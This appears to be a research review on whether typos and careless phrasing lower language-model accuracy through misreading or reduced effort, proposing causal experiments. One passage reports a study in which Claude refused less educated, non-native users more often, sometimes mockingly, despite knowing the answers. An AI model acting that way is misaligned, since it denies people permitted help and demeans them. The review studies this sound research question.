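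Zhou and colleagues found that mechanics, which includes spelling and punctuation, was one of the two aspects of a request most strongly linked to the quality of the answer. The link remained when they compared requests with similar meanings. They still conclude that the quality gap comes less from surface mistakes than from organisation and word choice, but bad spelling and punctuation seem to matter too, even though the models don't reproduce them. The analysis can't show whether they matter because they hide what the user wants or because they change how the model responds. The quality scores are also imprecise, since they came from a model whose ratings correlated at only 0.55 with those of two human raters.

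### What happens when the model is told who is asking

The simplest way to test whether a model gives worse answers to people it takes to be uneducated is to vary the description of the person and keep the question the same. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answer 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school science questions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied in education, country of origin and whether the user was a native English speaker.

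On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. The differences on the science questions were smaller and were clear only for Claude. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude declined to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. The other two models rarely declined to answer anyone.

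Claude told one user that a question was "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When other users asked the questions it had refused, Claude answered correctly, so it had the knowledge and hadn't misread anything. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found mocking or condescending language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to highly educated ones.

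This is strong evidence that a model's guess about the user can change its answer, but the models didn't have to guess from typos. A biography of a villager with little schooling is a far clearer cue than "paoer" for "paper". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies exaggerate. Some of Claude's mocking replies were in a made-up rustic dialect, as if it were playing the character described instead of talking to a user. The models date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since.

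Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) found a similar pattern in teaching. In *Marked Pedagogies*, they gave four popular models student essays to comment on, along with information about the student's identity, learning needs or motivation. Their article for The Learning Agency reports that the feedback changed with this information even though the essay stayed the same. The Hechinger Report summarises the pattern as more praise and less criticism for some groups of students. The warmer feedback was less helpful, because criticism is much of what makes feedback useful. In the graduate-school study, by contrast, the slightly warmer answers kept their content.

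Models can also respond to a user's manner even when the prompt doesn't describe the user. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), one model's accuracy was 10.4 points lower when the prompt was sycophantic than when it was neutral, 6.7 points lower when it was threatening and 3.9 points lower when it was very rude. Only threats clearly lowered ChatGPT-4o's accuracy, by 2.1 points. The prompts were easy to read, so unreadable words can't explain the losses. But they contained extra text unrelated to the question, which could have distracted the models, as irrelevant facts in a maths problem can, without any change in their effort.

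### Medical advice that changes with the wording

The most worrying results come from tests on patients' messages. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, on about 200 health questions. Some were posts from an online forum, and others were made up to look like messages from cancer patients. The researchers changed each message in nine ways that didn't alter the medical facts, then checked whether the model told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a lab test or something similar.

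To allow for random flips, the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original. The table shows the remaining changes for the question of managing at home, in percentage points averaged over the four models. The last column counts only switches to home care that disagreed with a clinician's judgment.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched to home care | Switched wrongly |
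|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Typos made the advice less stable, but they didn't clearly push it towards home care. The estimate for that switch is 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Typos also slightly raised the share of patients who lost a recommendation to see a clinician, by 1.9 points. Press coverage has made the effect sound larger. Zewe, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reports that all nine changes raised self-management advice by 7 to 9 percent. In the paper, figures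 of about that size are for advice that changed in either direction. The average shift towards home care was about 4.6 points by the paper's calculation.

Some of the changed advice could be a reasonable inference. In the "uncertain" version, a patient who had written "I've developed a rash" now wrote "I think I've developed a rash". This gives the model less reason to believe that there is a rash, so different advice might be justified. This explanation works less well for colourful language, because "Oh god, I've developed a rash" suggests that the patient is alarmed, which gives the model little reason to recommend home care. The model might instead have learned to take dramatic people less seriously. The clinicians also judged most of the extra switches to home care to be mistakes, which counts against calling the changes reasonable.

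Damaged tokens don't explain the pattern well. Writing a message in capitals changes far more of its tokens than writing it in lower case, yet lower case moved more patients to home care (5.2 points, compared with 3.6 for capitals). All-lower-case text looks casual, so this could be a learned response to informality. However, the margins of error overlap, and swapping the patient's gender had just as large an effect without making the message harder to read or more careless.

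A model's guess about the writer's gender may affect its advice. After removing every mention of gender, the researchers asked each model to guess whether the patient was a man or a woman. Its advice then changed by different amounts for patients it guessed were men and those it guessed were women. This is closer to a guess about the user than anything in the graduate-school study, because the model had to infer gender from the text alone.

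The researchers describe the results as general brittleness, meaning that irrelevant changes can shift the advice in either direction. They don't claim that any particular change reliably makes models less careful. A second experiment, in which models diagnosed patients from written cases and simulated conversations, supports this view. Each of seven changes lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and typos lowered it about as much as capitals or a swapped gender. If models responded specifically to careless writing, typos should have had a noticeably different effect from swapping the gender, which leaves the writing as neat as before.

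Such changes seem to affect people less than models. According to Zewe, follow-up work by the same group found that the changes didn't affect the accuracy of human clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also compares clinicians with models.

### Where careless writing makes little difference

Language models often don't mark down careless text when asked to grade it, which suggests they haven't learned a general bias against it. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), a scoring system built on a language model gave almost the same marks to written answers until about 30% of the characters were wrong, far more than most people would ever mistype. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did find that models marked work differently depending on its style, even when told to ignore it, but the bias depended on the subject and was minimal in maths and programming.

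Style may therefore matter most where quality is partly a matter of opinion. That would fit the other evidence. The clearest shifts are in essay feedback and medical advice, while typos barely affected the maths scores of the same models that gave shorter graduate-school advice. But grading is a different task from answering, so a model could mark a badly spelled answer fairly and still reply carelessly to a badly spelled question.

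Misreading may also cause some apparent differences in treatment. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added typical mistakes of English learners to sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. Preposition errors lowered accuracy by 4.1 points when the right answer fit a gender stereotype about jobs and by 12.4 points when it went against one. Wrong determiners, such as "a" for "the", lowered accuracy by only 1.8 and 3.7 points.

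Across five models, the kinds of error that made sentences hardest to understand generally also increased bias the most, with a correlation of 0.76. The models seem to have fallen back on learned stereotypes when the grammar no longer gave them a clear answer. Similarly, a model that can't quite make out the symptoms in a patient's message might rely more on its guess about the patient. The resulting advice would look like prejudice against careless writers, even though clearer text would have prevented it.

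## Whether more reasoning recovers the loss

Many current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this "thinking" mode on or off. This seems to offer a simple test of the two explanations. If typos lower accuracy by making a model reason less, its written reasoning should be shorter for a mistyped question than for a clean one, and making it reason more should restore its accuracy. If the typos have removed information it needed, such as a number, more reasoning can't recover it.

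The test has a weakness, because a model can also use its reasoning to work out what a garbled question means. For example, "2 pads of pazer a week" contains enough clues to recover "paper". If thinking restores accuracy, the model may have been making too little effort before, or it may have misread the question and then corrected itself. We learn more when accuracy doesn't recover, since that suggests lack of effort wasn't the main problem.

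### Opposite results from two studies

Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same 164 GSM8K problems with thinking off and on. Thinking raised its score on the clean problems from 78.7% to 88.4%, so they measured each loss from the clean score in the same mode. The last column shows how much thinking raised accuracy on each version. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Version | Loss, thinking off | Loss, thinking on | Gain from thinking |
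|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 9.7 |
| Random letters replaced | 7.3 | None | 17.0 |
| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 | 14.7 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Conversational phrasing | 6.4 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| Prepared-talk phrasing | 4.3 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Heavy dictation rewrite | 27.0 | 33.5 | 3.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning model tolerates typing errors but not spoken phrasing. Thinking did raise Qwen's accuracy on conversational questions, to 82.9%, which is higher than its accuracy on clean questions with thinking off. But thinking helped almost as much on clean questions, so a gap between the two remained.

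Zhu and colleagues found the reverse for typing errors. They ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high", on 100 questions from each of four tests. Its clean average was almost the same in both modes (90.8% and 90.5%), but typos cost it more when it reasoned. These are the losses in percentage points:

| Test | Neighbouring key, none | Neighbouring key, high | Swapped letters, none | Swapped letters, high |
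|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 (a gain) | 8 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. This is a conjecture, because they could see GPT-5.4's answers but not its internal processing.

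The same study also tested an older method, asking a model to reason step by step in its answer. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-4o's clean score from 42% to 90% and its score with swapped letters from 40% to 70%. The loss from swapped letters therefore grew from 2 points to 20, even though the model solved far more of the mistyped problems. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o failed most of the problems even when they had no typos, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Across all four tests, neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by an average of 5.3 points, with or without the step-by-step prompt.

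### What could explain the conflict

Both samples are small. If Qwen's answers flip at random as often as Hu and colleagues found in clean reruns, chance would typically change each loss on 164 problems by about 2 points and the difference between two losses by about 3. The recovery from random letters is probably real. The contrast between typing and speech is less certain, since thinking recovered 5.0 points for neighbouring-key errors and 0.9 for conversational phrasing.

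The gap between no reasoning and high effort in GPT-5.4's average loss from neighbouring-key errors is harder to attribute to chance, because the average covers 400 questions. But most of the gap comes from HellaSwag. Without that test, the average loss is 10.3 points with no reasoning and 12.0 with high effort. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss, so the effect of reasoning depends on the task even for one model.

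The GSM8K results conflict partly because only Hu and colleagues kept typos out of the numerals, and reasoning can't recover a number that a typo has changed. This can't explain the BoolQ and HellaSwag results, where few answers depend on a number.

Hu and colleagues' set-up may also have lowered Qwen's scores. Their main runs stopped each answer after 256 to 512 tokens. Thinking used all of those tokens and left no answer to score, so they switched it off. The comparison with thinking on presumably had a higher limit, but if that limit was still tight, unfinished reasoning would have been marked as an error. Without thinking, Qwen scored 78.7% on clean text, well below the 93.2% that Zhuo and colleagues report for the same model on GSM8K.

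Hu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning recovers the losses when the original tokens survive but not otherwise. This fits poorly with their finding that thinking completely recovered the loss from replacing a random letter, which usually breaks up a word's token and did more damage than any other typing error they tested. The results fit better with the idea that recovery depends on whether the question still contains enough clues to its original meaning. "Pazer" leaves enough clues. When a heavy rewrite has changed the meaning, thinking widens the gap between clean and rewritten problems, because the model solves more of the clean ones but still can't answer a question it never received. About one in ten conversational versions also failed the meaning check. Unless the 164 problems excluded them, part of the remaining 5.5-point loss would persist however long the model reasoned.

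### Reasoning that repairs the question

In Zhuo and colleagues' test with invisible characters, Qwen3-30B often made such a repair by beginning its answer with a clean copy of the problem, even with thinking mode off. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they began with this copy.

| What the model wrote first | Share of answers | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate copy | 22.4% | 93% |
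| A copy with errors or gaps | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

When the model copied the problem accurately, it did about as well as on clean text, where it scored 94.1%. Problems that are easy to copy may also be easier to solve, which would exaggerate the benefit of accurate copying. But telling the model to remove the noise first raised its score from 43.4% to 66.0% with thinking off, and from 57.5% to 72.8% with thinking on. The instruction mainly added a repair step, so the gain is better evidence of misreading than of low effort.

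This kind of repair has limits. When the researchers inserted three invisible characters after each visible one, rather than just one, the model scored 2.6% with thinking off and 2.2% with it on, although every letter of the problem was still there. The models that Lou and Shin tested on law exam questions did worse when typos affected up to half of the words, even though they explicitly mentioned the typos. Thinking also doesn't reliably help with tasks that involve individual characters, which *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when it had one worked example, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on four of the easier tasks.

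### A mathematical limit, and what it proves

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, argue mathematically that longer reasoning dampens the effect of a disturbed input but can never remove it. They treat reasoning as a series of steps, each of which combines the result of the previous step with the original question. Let δ be the size of the difference between the noisy and clean questions, and εₖ the size of the difference in the model's internal state after k steps. They assume that each step passes on at most a fixed fraction γ of the earlier difference, with γ below 1, and adds at most C times the difference in the question:

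εₖ ≤ γ × εₖ₋₁ + C × δ

Over many steps, the upper limit on the difference approaches C × δ ÷ (1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.5, and C and δ are both 1. A difference that starts at 5 can be at most 3.5 after one step, then 2.75, then 2.375, with the limit approaching 2. The limit doesn't approach zero because the model goes back to the noisy question at every step.

The paper's conclusion is stronger than its argument supports, because the inequality sets an upper limit on the difference but doesn't show that any difference must remain. A model that immediately corrected "pazer" would satisfy the inequality with no difference left.

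The dampening is also in doubt, because the formula doesn't show that more steps help. In the paper's set-up, the noisy and clean runs start from the same blank state, so the difference after the first step can be at most C × δ, which is 1 in this example. That maximum then rises with each step, to 1.5 and then 1.75, approaching 2.

Wang and colleagues tested changes to the wording of instructions, but not typos. On a set of competition maths problems, a Llama model trained on another model's long reasoning gave more consistent answers than the standard version, with an inconsistency score of 0.158 compared with 0.366. Some of this difference may come from its higher accuracy (64.8% compared with 45.8%), because correct answers to the same problem agree with each other.

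### Agents that reason about noise

An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task, has more chances to recover from a confusing request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 models on tasks such as customer service and food delivery. Their "user noise" consists of vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic and requests that test the limits of the agent's knowledge, so it is closer to rambling speech than to typos. A language model generated this noise from a prompt that the researchers had tuned to disrupt the agents as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

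The researchers conclude that thinking models were generally less robust than non-thinking ones, but the two groups contain different models. The results include both thinking and non-thinking versions of eight models, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows their average success rates.

| Tasks | Mode | No noise | User noise | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Thinking off | 61.9% | 54.9% | 7.0 |
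| τ²-bench | Thinking on | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| VitaBench | Thinking off | 40.1% | 31.5% | 8.6 |
| VitaBench | Thinking on | 43.3% | 35.4% | 7.9 |

Thinking raised success rates with and without noise, but the loss from noise stayed about the same. The result was similar for Qwen on conversational questions. The researchers read the thinking models' reasoning and often found that a model had mistaken the noise for an important clue and built a seemingly logical argument on it.

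### When models do reason less

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report whether typos or spoken phrasing shortened a model's reasoning. The closest paired measurements are in *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which tested five models on the same problems alone and in other settings, such as after a long passage of Shakespeare or as the second question in a conversation. All five generally reasoned less when the problem didn't stand alone. With the Shakespeare passage added, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on olympiad maths problems fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%.

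Misreading doesn't seem to be the cause. In the sample of reasoning the researchers read, the models briefly dismissed the extra text as irrelevant and showed no confusion about the task. With the extra text, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter up to the first possible answer and 36% shorter after it, where the model checks its work. The researchers then took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46% with about 16,000 tokens of it. Since the reasoning up to the cut was identical, the irrelevant text must have made the model stop sooner.

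This is the clearest evidence that a model can understand a request and still reason less about it. The cause was irrelevant text rather than careless writing. A few hundred irrelevant tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier problems, so a long, rambling dictation might have a similar effect. Rodionov and colleagues also forced extra checks, but these worked less well with the irrelevant text present, so restoring the effort wasn't a complete remedy.

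Changing only the style of a model's own reasoning can also shorten it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models partway through problems they could solve, changed what they had written and let them continue. In one condition, another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, which removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences, compared with 15.3% normally. The reasoning became shorter in seven of the nine models, by about 60% in three of them, and much longer in the other two. Accuracy stayed high but fell more consistently than after any other change.

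The paraphrase was tidier than the original, and it led to less checking. When the researchers inserted random characters into the reasoning, all nine models wrote more. These results don't fit the idea that careless-looking text makes models careless. Mistyped questions might therefore make a model work harder, although it may not treat a user's text the way it treats its own.

### What the measures of effort miss

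Turning on thinking lets a model reason more, but it doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. With thinking on or off, a model could reason less about a mistyped question than about a clean one. Comparing the two modes therefore can't rule out reduced reasoning as a cause of the loss unless researchers also measure or fix how much the model reasons.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
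| Effort setting | Whether the model may reason at length | How much it reasons about each question |
| Reasoning tokens | How much it writes before answering | Whether the text is useful |
| Steps taken by an agent | How many actions it tries | Whether it is making progress or repeating mistakes |
| Answer length | How much the user receives | Padding and hidden reasoning |
| Expressions of doubt | Whether it seems to check its work | Whether the checks find anything |

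The number of reasoning tokens a model uses is a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues' largest reduction in reasoning tokens was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on hard science questions asked as the second turn of a conversation, but the model's accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Longer reasoning can also accompany mistakes. *NumPert* (2025) had models check factual claims after changing the numbers in them. When the change made a number negative, Qwen3-32B used an average of 847 reasoning tokens for wrong answers and 339 for right ones, probably because difficult claims caused both the long reasoning and the mistakes.

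When a question contains typos, a model may also use tokens to work out what it means before starting to solve it. If the model used 200 tokens to decipher the question and 200 fewer to check its answer, the total would be unchanged, even though it had done less work on the problem itself.

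## How experiments can separate misreading from reduced effort

Typos damage some of a question's content and also make it look careless. An experiment that adds or removes typos changes both, so either misreading or reduced effort could usually explain its result. To tell them apart, researchers have to damage the content without changing how careless the text looks, or the reverse.

### The two causal paths

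Noise could lead to a wrong answer along either of these paths:

- noise → damaged content → the model misreads the question → wrong answer
- noise → sign of a careless writer or casual setting → the model puts in less effort → wrong answer

Statisticians would call effort a mediator, meaning a step through which a cause has its effect. Causal mediation analysis splits a total effect into the part that passes through the mediator and the part that doesn't. Let A(question, effort) be the model's accuracy on one version of a question at a given level of effort:

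Direct effect = A(noisy, usual effort on clean) − A(clean, usual effort on clean)

Mediated effect = A(noisy, usual effort on noisy) − A(noisy, usual effort on clean)

Suppose a model scores 80% on clean questions and 70% on noisy ones, but would score 72% on the noisy ones if it used as much effort on them as on the clean ones. The direct effect of the noise is then −8 points and the effect mediated by reduced effort is −2, which together make up the 10-point loss. The 72% is hard to measure because the model never uses that much effort on noisy questions by itself, so the experimenter has to make it do so.

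The split doesn't match the two explanations exactly. The direct effect includes everything that bypasses effort, such as a refusal based on a guess about the user's education. Misreading can also shorten the reasoning. A model that mistakes Miguel's problem for a one-step sum will write less, because that sum needs less working. Reduced effort can also cause misreading, since a model that puts in less effort may read less carefully.

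### Restoring the clean tokens

Zhu and colleagues replaced the tokens of every mistyped word with those of the correct word. On 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters, all four of their open models were then as accurate as they had been without the typos. The researchers conclude that typos damage only the tokens and leave the models' reasoning intact, because correct tokens would not have helped if typos had harmed the reasoning itself.

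However, as in the experiment that restored both attention and content, this repair removes the text's careless appearance along with the damage. If the typos had reduced the model's effort, its performance would recover just as completely, so the result fits both misreading and reduced effort.

A partial repair has the same weakness. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced about three of the roughly 75 token embeddings in each problem with similar embeddings from nearby positions in the clean question. Accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text. Each replacement restored some content, but it also removed a sign of carelessness. Repairing only the words that the answer depends on, and leaving the other typos in place, would be more informative.

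### Typos in sentences that don't matter

Zhu and colleagues also ran a similar test. They used GSM8K problems to which other researchers had added an irrelevant sentence. They swapped letters either in the content needed for the answer or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. The results cover 400 comparisons across four models.

Typos in the relevant content lowered accuracy by 21.0 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 28.0), while typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2). If typos anywhere in a message reduced the model's effort, accuracy should have fallen by about the same amount in both cases. This difference is the best evidence so far that misreading causes most of the loss from typos in arithmetic.

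The interval is still wide enough to include a learned shift of several points. Such a shift could explain a typical loss, since ordinary typos and spoken phrasing typically lower scores by only about 2 to 6 points in total. The 21-point loss may also be due in large part to changed numbers, because the swaps could alter numerals in the relevant content.

The irrelevant sentence may also be a weak cue, because a model that sets it aside early may ignore its spelling too. Researchers could repeat the test with typos scattered through the whole message, leaving all numerals unchanged and misspelling only small words that any reader can correct.

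### Restoring the meaning and leaving the text as it was

The restored-token test would be more useful if it gave the model the correct content while keeping the original text in view. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, did this with languages that models read poorly. They left each question in its original language but began the model's reasoning with a correct English translation, written as the model's own understanding of the question.

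On the easiest maths problems, an opening that translated the question into English raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29.3% to 88.0%. On English questions, where the opening added no information, accuracy was 96.5% without it and 95.2% with it. The gain in Swahili therefore came from the translation and not from the opening's encouraging tone.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote a different one. Using their formula, they attribute about 59 points of the 67-point gap between Swahili and English to understanding the question, 2 to writing the final answer, and the remaining 6 to reasoning, though they didn't measure the reasoning part directly.

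A question in Swahili doesn't look careless, so this result is only weak evidence about typos, but the method could easily be adapted to test them. The prompt would contain a mistyped question, and the model's reasoning would start with the question's correct meaning. If misreading caused the loss in performance, the model should recover almost completely. Much of the loss should remain under the learned-shift explanation, because the message still looks careless. However, models tend to continue in the style of the reasoning they are given, so a tidy opening might also increase effort.

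Much of the loss remained in a medical study that did something similar by chance. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in three ways: as a clinician would, as a patient with money and work worries, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% with the clinician's version and 54.6% and 53.1% with the patients' versions.

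In 84 of the retellings about money and work, the program also copied the original case word for word after the patient's story. Accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's version (interval 3.2 to 10.6). Missing information can't explain this gap, because these retellings included every original sentence.

That doesn't make it evidence of reduced effort, because the patient's story was there too, and extra text can mislead a model by itself. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%.

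### Five further designs

Each of these designs changes either the content or the careless look, or controls the effort directly.

| Design | Misreading predicts | Learned shift predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Careless preamble before a clean question | No more loss than with a tidy preamble | Extra loss |
| Fluent text with the same information missing | As much loss as with noisy text | Less loss than with noisy text |
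| Model restates the noisy question and a fresh copy answers | Mistakes carry over, so little recovery | Nearly full recovery |
| Same amount of reasoning on both versions | Loss remains | Loss shrinks or disappears |
| Changing internal activations that track the user or effort | Little change in accuracy | Accuracy moves with the activations |

### A careless preamble

An experiment can put a careless preamble, such as "hey sry on the bus, 1 more for u", before a cleanly written question. The preamble contains nothing the model needs, so misreading it can't cause a drop in accuracy. The control should be a tidy preamble of the same length, because any irrelevant text can lower accuracy or shorten a model's reasoning.

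*TEMPER* (2026) shows how to control for length. Rewriting maths and science problems in emotional language lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, but accuracy on neutral paraphrases lengthened by the same proportion stayed within 2 points of the original, so length doesn't explain the loss. The emotional content might have distracted the models, though, so the loss isn't necessarily due to reduced effort.

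Poole-Dayan and colleagues put biographies before their questions to tell the model who was writing. With a careless preamble, the model would have to infer this, as it does with a real message.

Earlier turns of a conversation can also serve as the preamble. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question fixed and varied what came before it. Llama 3.1 tended to repeat its earlier behaviour, and this tendency was stronger for refusals and for telling users what they want to hear than for made-up facts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted mistakes in a model's own earlier answers. More planted mistakes led to lower accuracy on the hundredth turn, and larger models were no less affected.

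These results show that a model can do worse on a readable question because of what came before it. But the planted mistakes were the model's own, which makes them a much stronger cue than a user's spelling. A direct test would put typos in the user's earlier messages and leave the final question clean.

### Fluent text with the same gaps

Suppose a typo makes "sheets" unreadable in Miguel's problem. A fluent version could leave out the same information by saying that a pad has "30 of them." If only the lost information causes errors, both versions should cause equally many, but the mistyped version should cause more if its careless look also matters.

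Hu and colleagues tested a heavy dictation rewrite that comes close to this design, but they didn't match the information it lost to the information the typos destroyed. Zhu and colleagues' homophone swaps also leave the text looking tidy. On 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 93% to 94% with the swaps and 95% without them. But the rest of the sentence may have made the intended words obvious, in which case the swaps removed little information.

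The hard part of this design is making the fluent version omit the same information that the typos remove. A typo rarely removes a word completely, and a model may recover more or less from the remaining letters than a person would. Researchers could ask the model to identify each damaged word separately, then leave out of the fluent version only the words it fails to identify. This assumes that the model recognizes damaged words as well while solving a problem as it does when shown them one at a time.

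### Restating the question for a fresh copy

In this design, the model restates the noisy question as it understands it. The same model then answers the restatement in a new conversation, without seeing the original. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) uses this procedure to remove misleading text from a prompt. The two-step method in *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) doesn't separate misreading from reduced effort, because it gives the answering model the original question along with the restatement.

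Results from Zhuo and colleagues suggest why a model solving a restated problem should not see the original. When they told Qwen3-30B to remove invisible characters before solving a problem, the share of answers that contained an accurate copy of the problem rose from 22% to 82%. But only 76% of the answers with an accurate copy were correct, compared with 94% on clean text. The model may have been accurately copying harder problems than before, or the noisy text may still have interfered after it was copied. Giving only the restatement to a new instance of the model would distinguish between these explanations.

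The closest published example is by Singh and colleagues, who had 11 of their models rewrite each account as a clinical case, leaving out money, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. Each model then answered from its own rewrite alone. This reduced the accuracy gap between the clinician's version, which served as a control, and the patients' versions from 9.8 points to 4.7. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the patients' versions and fell by 1.2 on the clinician's. Asking the models to reason step by step and ignore the patient's way of speaking reduced the gap only to 7.7 points.

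The models could evidently extract much of what they needed from accounts that they had answered wrongly, but they may not have understood those accounts the first time. In one case, a patient with dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinician's version has "no hallucinations". Given the clinician's wording, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, but given the patient's, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations. They seem to have read the patient's denial of hallucinations as a report of them. A rewriting step could correct that kind of misreading, so recovery after a restatement isn't proof of reduced effort.

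### A worked example

These invented figures show what a restatement experiment could establish. The restated clean questions control for any harm caused by restating itself.

| What the answering model sees | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Clean question | 80% |
| Noisy question | 70% |
| Restatement of the clean question | 79% |
| Restatement of the noisy question | 78% |

Restating a clean question lowers the score by 1 point. After restatement, the score on noisy questions is 1 point below the score on clean ones, instead of 10. Most of the information needed for the answers must have survived the noise, and the model could extract it. This would rule out words that no reader could restore, such as "heat" transcribed as "feet", as the source of most of the loss.

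More accurate answers after restating the question wouldn't show that the model had been making too little effort, because it may read better when it isn't also trying to solve the problem. It may have filled gaps from memory if the problem was in its training data. It may also have done part of the work in the restatement, for instance by writing that Miguel uses 60 sheets a week when the question left that number to be calculated. People could check for such additions by comparing each restatement with the clean question, without knowing which restatements led to right answers.

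Researchers could add another condition in which they make the accurate restatements look careless, without damaging any words, and give them to another fresh copy of the model. If accuracy stayed near 78%, the careless look would be very unlikely to have caused the original loss. If accuracy fell back towards 70%, the look would be the likely cause. The changes would have to be mild, because removing capitals and punctuation can make a problem harder to follow.

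The result would be easier to interpret if accuracy did not recover. If the model scored 71% on the restated noisy questions, and its wrong answers followed from mistakes in the restatements, that would be direct evidence of misreading.

### A fixed amount of reasoning

Researchers can hold the amount of reasoning constant by stopping the model at a token limit, or by adding a word such as "wait" whenever it starts to finish early. They would then compare the clean and noisy versions at several limits, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Switching on a thinking mode isn't enough, because it doesn't set how much the model reasons.

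If the model scores lower on the noisy version at every token limit, it lacks information that more reasoning can't supply. If it scores lower only at low limits, working out the question probably uses some of the tokens. If reduced effort were the cause, the model would score the same on both versions at any given limit, but would reason less about the noisy one when it could choose how much to reason.

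The reverse experiment estimates how much harm the shorter reasoning could do. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens on a clean question and 300 on its noisy version. Researchers could cut off its reasoning on the clean question at 300 tokens. If accuracy fell as far as it does with noise, the shorter reasoning would be enough to explain the loss. A forced cut can interrupt a calculation, though, so it isn't equivalent to the model stopping on its own.

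This problem doesn't arise in the experiment where Rodionov and colleagues had a model continue nearly finished reasoning. Researchers could repeat it with a clean or a mistyped question in the prompt, instead of different amounts of irrelevant text. The reasoning would already contain the correct interpretation of the question, so typos should make little difference if they only cause misreading. If the model stopped sooner when the question was mistyped, the typos would be reducing its effort.

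Graders can also examine the model's written reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* distinguishes between a model that refuses, one that gives up and guesses, and one that reasons carefully in the wrong direction. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered the share of written reasoning that matched the reference solution by 12 points, about as much as it lowered accuracy. The explanations remained coherent, so the model seems to have worked carefully on the wrong problem. The same grading would show whether typos have a similar effect.

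### Changing activations inside the model

A model that adjusts its effort to the writer must represent something about the writer in its hidden states. Researchers could look for this representation by collecting pairs of messages with the same content, one written carefully and one carelessly, and averaging the difference between their hidden states. Adding this average difference to the hidden states while the model reads a clean question would make the model represent the question as carelessly written, without changing its text. Subtracting it while the model reads a noisy question would make the model represent that question as carefully written.

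If the learned-shift explanation is right, adding the difference should lower accuracy on clean questions and subtracting it should raise accuracy on noisy ones. If misreading is the cause, neither should change accuracy much. A similar difference between short and long reasoning could hold effort at the level seen on clean questions while the model answers a noisy one. This would produce the missing 72% figure in the mediation example.

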